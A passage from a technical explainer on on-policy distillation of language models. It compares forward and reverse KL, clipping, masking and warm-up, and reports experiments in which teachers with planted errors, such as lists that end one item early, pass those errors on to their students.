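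These results are compatible with the collapses. Errors that vary from one attempt to the next can partly cancel out, as randomly reversed rewards do, but the penalty on an end marker is the same in every finished answer, so more training only makes the student better at avoiding it.

### Clipping, masking and warm-up

Clipping replaces any advantage outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. With a lower limit of −2, for example, an advantage of −20 becomes −2. Compression shrinks large advantages but keeps their order:

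compressed advantage = sign of the advantage × ln(1 + its size)

This turns −20 into −3.04 but barely changes −0.1, which becomes −0.095. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average scores on the seven tests were:

| Teacher | Ordinary OPD | Clipped | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, reinforcement-trained | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| 4B, reinforcement-trained | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

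All six scores beat the reward-only average of 22.4%. Compression worked better with the smaller teacher and clipping with the larger one. The paper suggests that a distant teacher's extreme scores contain more bias, which compression preserves and clipping cuts off. However, the gains are small, and the student that stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 was also trained with clipping.

Cui and colleagues masked overlong answers, ignoring every attempt that reached the length limit. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, this raised average accuracy over four contests by 3.08 points, from 10.16% to 13.24%. The student had scored 1.44% before OPD. Near the end of training, only about a tenth of its attempts still contributed. Masking raised accuracy by 2.58 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but by only 0.51 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

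Training the student on good worked solutions before OPD did better still. This warm-up raised the final average to 16.38%, 6.22 points above ordinary OPD, and the student never began to write overlong answers. But Cui and colleagues don't give the warmed-up student's score before OPD, so the warm-up alone could have produced the whole improvement.

Zhang and colleagues do give that score for their own warmed-up students. On the same four contests, OPD raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average by less than a percentage point, from 20.1% to 20.9%. It raised the 4-billion student's average from 47.0% to 50.8% and the 8-billion student's from 52.9% to 58.1%.

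They also report that the 4-billion-parameter student's chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts fell from 71.5% to 67.2%. This may not be a real loss. The scores before OPD appear to be direct counts of problems solved at least once, while the later ones come from repeatedly resampling the eight attempts, which counts a problem solved once in eight as only about 0.66 of a problem.

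Another remedy is to show the student which tokens the teacher would have preferred. According to Zhang's survey, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this by comparing the two models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens at each step. Zhang, Liao and colleagues switch to forward KL only where the student gives those tokens too little probability, which raises that probability directly. Without a warm-up, their method improved on ordinary OPD by 1.7 to 2.5 points in mathematics and added at most 7% to the training time.

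To look for these problems before training, a developer can have the teacher score a few hundred of the untrained student's answers and read those with the highest average scores. The developer doesn't need correct labels to spot long or repetitive answers among them. Comparing the two models' end markers is even easier.

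## Teachers given deliberate faults

When a teacher's mistakes arise naturally, it is hard to tell which of the student's mistakes came from the teacher. Researchers can instead plant a known error in the teacher and count how often the student makes it before and after training. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for on-policy distillation (OPD) in *ErrOPD* and found that the direction of the KL divergence largely determines whether a student learns a rare error in a short training run.

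### A list that ends one item early

Li and colleagues gave models eight items, such as products matching a shopping query, and asked for a list with an ID and a score for each. They trained teachers from four model families on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended 19% to 22% of their own lists early. The students, which had trained on complete lists, did this in at most about one in 800 lists.

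The student wrote the lists during training and the teacher scored them, under forward KL as well as reverse KL. After 42 training steps, the share of lists that ended early had changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | +13.4 | less than +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | +19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | +19.7 | less than +0.05 |
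| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | +16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | +14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | +23.4 | 0 |

Students trained with forward KL therefore became much worse than the untrained student at writing complete lists. Students trained with reverse KL did learn from their teachers. In the Qwen3 pair, reverse KL brought the student's item scores closer to the teacher's than forward KL did, but barely changed the student's decision to end the list.

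Other planted errors gave the same result. One teacher wrote database queries that returned two rows instead of one in 12.9% of the samples where the mistake was possible. When the mistake was possible on every training question, the forward-KL student made it 13.5% of the time and the reverse-KL student never did. Another teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after its query. The forward-KL student learned to keep writing after the query, where it should have stopped, but it never wrote the teacher's sentence.

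### Why forward KL passes on a rare error faster

Suppose the student has just written the seventh item and must either end the list, which is the error, or continue. The student ends the list with probability p, and the teacher would end it with probability q. A language model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The student's log-odds of the error, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal its score for ending the list minus its score for continuing.

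Under forward KL, a training step changes each score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. The error's score changes by q − p, and the score for continuing by (1 − q) − (1 − p) = −(q − p), each times the step size. The log-odds of the error therefore change by 2(q − p) times the step size.

Under reverse KL, each score changes by the option's probability under the student, multiplied by the amount by which its teacher advantage exceeds the average. Let A be the advantage of ending the list and B the advantage of continuing. The average is pA + (1 − p)B, so ending the list exceeds it by (1 − p)(A − B). The error's score changes by p(1 − p)(A − B), and the score for continuing changes by the same amount in the other direction. Since A is ln q − ln p and B is ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p), A − B is the difference between the teacher's log-odds and the student's. For the same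 step size, the log-odds change by:

forward KL: 2(q − p)

reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive the same updates for a full vocabulary.

In the paper's example, q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007. Forward KL gives 2 × 0.1993, or about 0.399. Under reverse KL, the log-odds are −1.39 for the teacher and −7.26 for the student, a large difference of 5.88, but multiplying it by 2p(1 − p) leaves only 0.0082. The push towards the error is therefore almost 50 times weaker under reverse KL. The gap closes as the student makes the error more often:

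| Student's probability of the error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.380 | 0.064 |
| 0.03 | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.146 |

The student here can match the teacher's whole distribution, so reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on one peak doesn't explain the difference. Both formulas push p up until it equals q, and reverse KL only slows the start.

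### Enlarging one update

Reverse KL might also have failed to pass on the error because the student rarely wrote it, so the teacher had little chance to score it. Li and colleagues tested this with a version of reverse KL that scores every possible token at each point, whether or not the student writes it, but after 42 steps only 2 of the Qwen3 student's 4,000 lists ended early. The learning rate didn't explain the difference either. At ten times the original rate, reverse KL changed the model's parameters more than forward KL did but raised the error rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL.

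They then enlarged reverse KL's update to the size of forward KL's at a single decision, whether to end the list after the seventh item or continue. They kept the update's direction and left all other updates unchanged. The Qwen3 student now ended 20% of its lists early and the Llama student 24%. Just tripling reverse KL's update at that decision gave the Qwen3 student an error rate of 7%.

The result of the opposite change also fits the explanation. When the researchers shrank forward KL's update at that decision to the size of reverse KL's, the Qwen3 student's error rate fell by about half and the Llama student never made the error.

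These experiments are good evidence that the size of the update matters, but the formula doesn't accurately predict how fast a student acquires the error. At the higher learning rate, it predicted a rise of 9.3 points under reverse KL, but the observed rise was 0.1. Over longer runs, it predicted that no student would acquire the error, but some did.

One likely reason is that the formula treats each decision separately. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) shows that an update at one point in a text also changes the model's predictions elsewhere, and that how much they change depends on how strongly the two points share parameters. In the list experiment, forward KL raised the log-odds of the error by about the same amount in nearly every list tested, even though the starting probabilities varied enormously.

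### When reverse KL passes on the error too

More training alone can be enough for a student to acquire the teacher's error. When Li and colleagues trained eight Qwen3 students with reverse KL for 210 steps instead of 42, three ended up making the error about as often as the teacher, while the other five made it at most once in 800 lists. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students acquired the error. Because runs with identical settings can end so differently, a single run in which the student doesn't acquire the error is weak evidence that the teacher is safe.

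A student picks up the teacher's error much sooner if it already makes that error occasionally. In 42 steps, the error rate of Qwen3 students rose by 11.7 percentage points when it started at 0.11%, but by only one point when it started at 0.05%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold for this faster learning was a starting error rate somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%.

A rare error can also spread through a related decision that the student makes often. To test this, the researchers built a student that often ran past the eighth item but never stopped after the seventh. The faulty teacher corrected the overruns but also raised the rate of early endings from zero to 9%. A teacher without the fault corrected the overruns just as well and caused almost no early endings. With reward extrapolation, which pushes a student beyond its teacher, the faulty teacher's student ended 95% of its lists early.

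The delay may not apply to habits that span many words. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, reverse-KL students adopted their teacher's characteristic phrases no matter how rarely they had used them before.

Reverse KL can keep out a teacher's errors, but it can also make the student less accurate. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions with teachers prepared specially for each task. Average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, depending largely on the learning rate. Mixing the two may not keep the error out. In the list experiment, a blend with only 5% forward KL raised the error rate by 9.6 points.

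The formulas apply to useful skills as well as errors, since q is the probability of something the teacher does. Reverse KL should therefore be slow to teach a good habit that the student almost never shows, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Why testing the most likely output can miss the error

Developers often test a model with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. If a student ends the list early with probability 0.2 and continues with probability 0.8, greedy decoding always continues. Developers therefore see no errors in the test, but when answers are sampled from the model's probabilities, a user gets a short list one time in five.

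This happened with the Qwen3 student trained with forward KL, which ended 13.4% of its sampled lists early even though 99.7% of its greedy outputs were valid. Greedy tests also showed nothing wrong with the Qwen3.5 students. They revealed part of the problem only for Olmo and Llama, where the share of valid outputs fell to about 90% and 93%, from a possible maximum of 95.3%.

Greedy decoding can even make a harmful teacher look helpful. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a student with less initial training on the task, so it had more to learn. They measured the relevance of the product it ranked highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under greedy decoding, distillation raised the score from 0.617 to at least 0.69 with either KL direction. When they sampled the outputs and counted early endings as failures, distillation raised the score by 0.090 with reverse KL but lowered it by 0.055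 with forward KL.

Discarding unreadable outputs before scoring can hide failures in a similar way. In 13 sets of checkpoints that each contained at least one working model and one failing model, choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on readable outputs picked a failing model 62% of the time, compared with an expected 30% for choosing at random. Scoring unreadable outputs as zero avoided the failing models in every set, but 13 sets are too few to measure these rates precisely.

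A developer should therefore audit sampled outputs, ideally with the same sampling settings that users will have. Before training, the developer can sample the teacher's outputs to find its errors, then count how often the untrained student makes each one. Finding the rare errors that reverse KL can amplify takes many samples. If the student's true rate for an error is 0.1%, there is a 45% chance that 800 outputs will contain no examples of it, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 outputs without the error. The rate of 0.0007 in the example above came from a sample of 1,424 lists. When Li and colleagues sampled about 300,000, the estimate fell to 0.00011.

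A common inherited error is easy to find after training. If it appears in 20% of the student's outputs, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of containing it at least once. If training continues, the developer has to repeat the test, because an error that is absent after 42 steps can appear later.

### Damaged game-playing teachers

Researchers planted faults in teachers before anyone applied OPD to language models. Czarnecki and colleagues took teachers that could solve small grid worlds and changed their preferred move at random in a quarter of the positions. Students that copied these teachers improved at first, then got worse as they learned the wrong moves, and finished with about 2 to 4 points. Adding the game's reward raised their final score to about 6.5.

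The score reached about 7, the level of the undamaged teacher, when the student copied the teacher only in positions where the teacher could expect a higher reward than the student could. This remedy depends on good estimates of how well the teacher and the student would do from each position.

*Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024) tested a similar combination on video games. Proximal policy distillation (PPD) trains the student on the game's reward using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPD also adds a penalty for differing from the teacher, measured by forward KL.

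To damage the teachers, Spigler added random noise to all their parameters. The students had about seven times as many parameters as the teachers and started from scratch. The games were four from Atari and four from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The table gives scores as fractions of the undamaged teacher's score, with Procgen students playing the levels they trained on. Miner is one of the four Procgen games:

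| How the student learned | Atari | Procgen | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Damaged teacher* | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Copying, while the teacher plays | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Copying, while the student plays | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| PPD | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Reward alone | 0.38 | 0.44 | – |

On Miner, the students that only copied the damaged teacher scored far below it, while the PPD student, which also learned from reward, matched it. The same happened on new levels, where the teacher scored 0.69, the copying students 0.36 and 0.48, and the PPD student 0.69.

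The planted damage explains little of this failure. With an undamaged teacher, students using the two kinds of copying still scored only 0.46 and 0.62 on Miner's training levels, so the damage lowered each score by about 0.05. Most of the shortfall came from the copying itself, which apparently works poorly on Miner within the two million steps of play that students had.

On the Atari games and on Procgen's training levels, students with damaged teachers also did at least as well on average as students trained on reward alone, though the Atari scores varied too much between games and runs to show a difference between copying and reward alone. The published scores don't show whether the same was true on new Procgen levels, because Spigler appears to have divided the scores of students with damaged teachers by the undamaged teachers' higher scores on training levels. Where a damaged teacher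 helped, the reason may be that the students trained only briefly. The original teachers had also learned from reward alone, for 10 million steps on Atari and 30 million on Procgen, and their score was 1 by definition. A damaged teacher can therefore save a student time and still leave it well below what it would achieve with longer training on reward.

### Learning from problems the teacher fails

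Most teachers have no planted faults but still get some problems wrong. A developer could drop those problems from the training data, but the scores the teacher gives on them may be partly useful. For example, a teacher that fails to finish a proof may give a good first step a high score.

The choice matters more in offline OPD, a cheaper variant in which the student writes its answers once, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses the stored scores. A bad score then affects the student repeatedly. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, propose keeping the failed problems but giving each of the student's answers to them a reduced weight:

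1. Have the teacher answer every training problem, and check which answers are right.
2. Train a copy of the student only on the problems the teacher got right.
3. For each of the student's stored answers to the other problems, measure how much this training changed the log-probability of each token, and smooth the changes over 33 tokens.
4. Put the answer in a high group if its average change is relatively favourable and steady, in a low group if the average is relatively unfavourable or the changes vary a lot, and otherwise in a middle group.
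5. Train the original student on all the problems, with a weight of 0.35, 0.25 or 0.15 for the three groups and 1 for problems the teacher got right.

The idea is that an answer resembles useful work if learning from the teacher's successes raises its probability, or at least lowers it less than that of other answers. This doesn't test whether the answer or the teacher's scores are correct.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B taught a 4-billion-parameter student mathematics and failed 28% of the training problems. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent on three contests with different weights for those problems:

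| Weight for problems the teacher failed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary offline OPD) | 66.4 | 58.0 | 40.5 | 55.0 |
| 0 (dropped) | 67.1 | 59.6 | 39.7 | 55.5 |
| 0.15 for every answer | 67.5 | 60.0 | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35, by group | 69.1 | 60.0 | 42.1 | 57.1 |

The student averaged 47.7% before distillation and scored well above that afterward even at full weight, so the teacher's failures reduced the gain but did not cause a loss. Ai and colleagues don't report a student trained on reward alone, so the results can't show whether the student would have done better without the teacher.

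The method also improved programming scores, from 42.7% to 44.5% on one benchmark and from 40.4% to 42.1% on another. But the researchers had no tests to run on the teacher's programming answers, so they counted any complete program in the right format as a success. A smaller student with 1.7 billion parameters gained up to 1.6 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. All the experiments used the same teacher and students from the same model family.

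Training the extra copy of the student roughly doubles the computing time, from 10.6 GPU-hours for ordinary offline OPD to about 22 for the full method. Versions in which the student keeps writing new answers took 36 to 48. Three-quarters of the improvement in mathematics came from giving every failed problem a weight of 0.15, which doesn't require the extra copy. The remaining half-point is small for a comparison on 90 contest problems, so a developer with limited compute could reasonably start with the single low weight.
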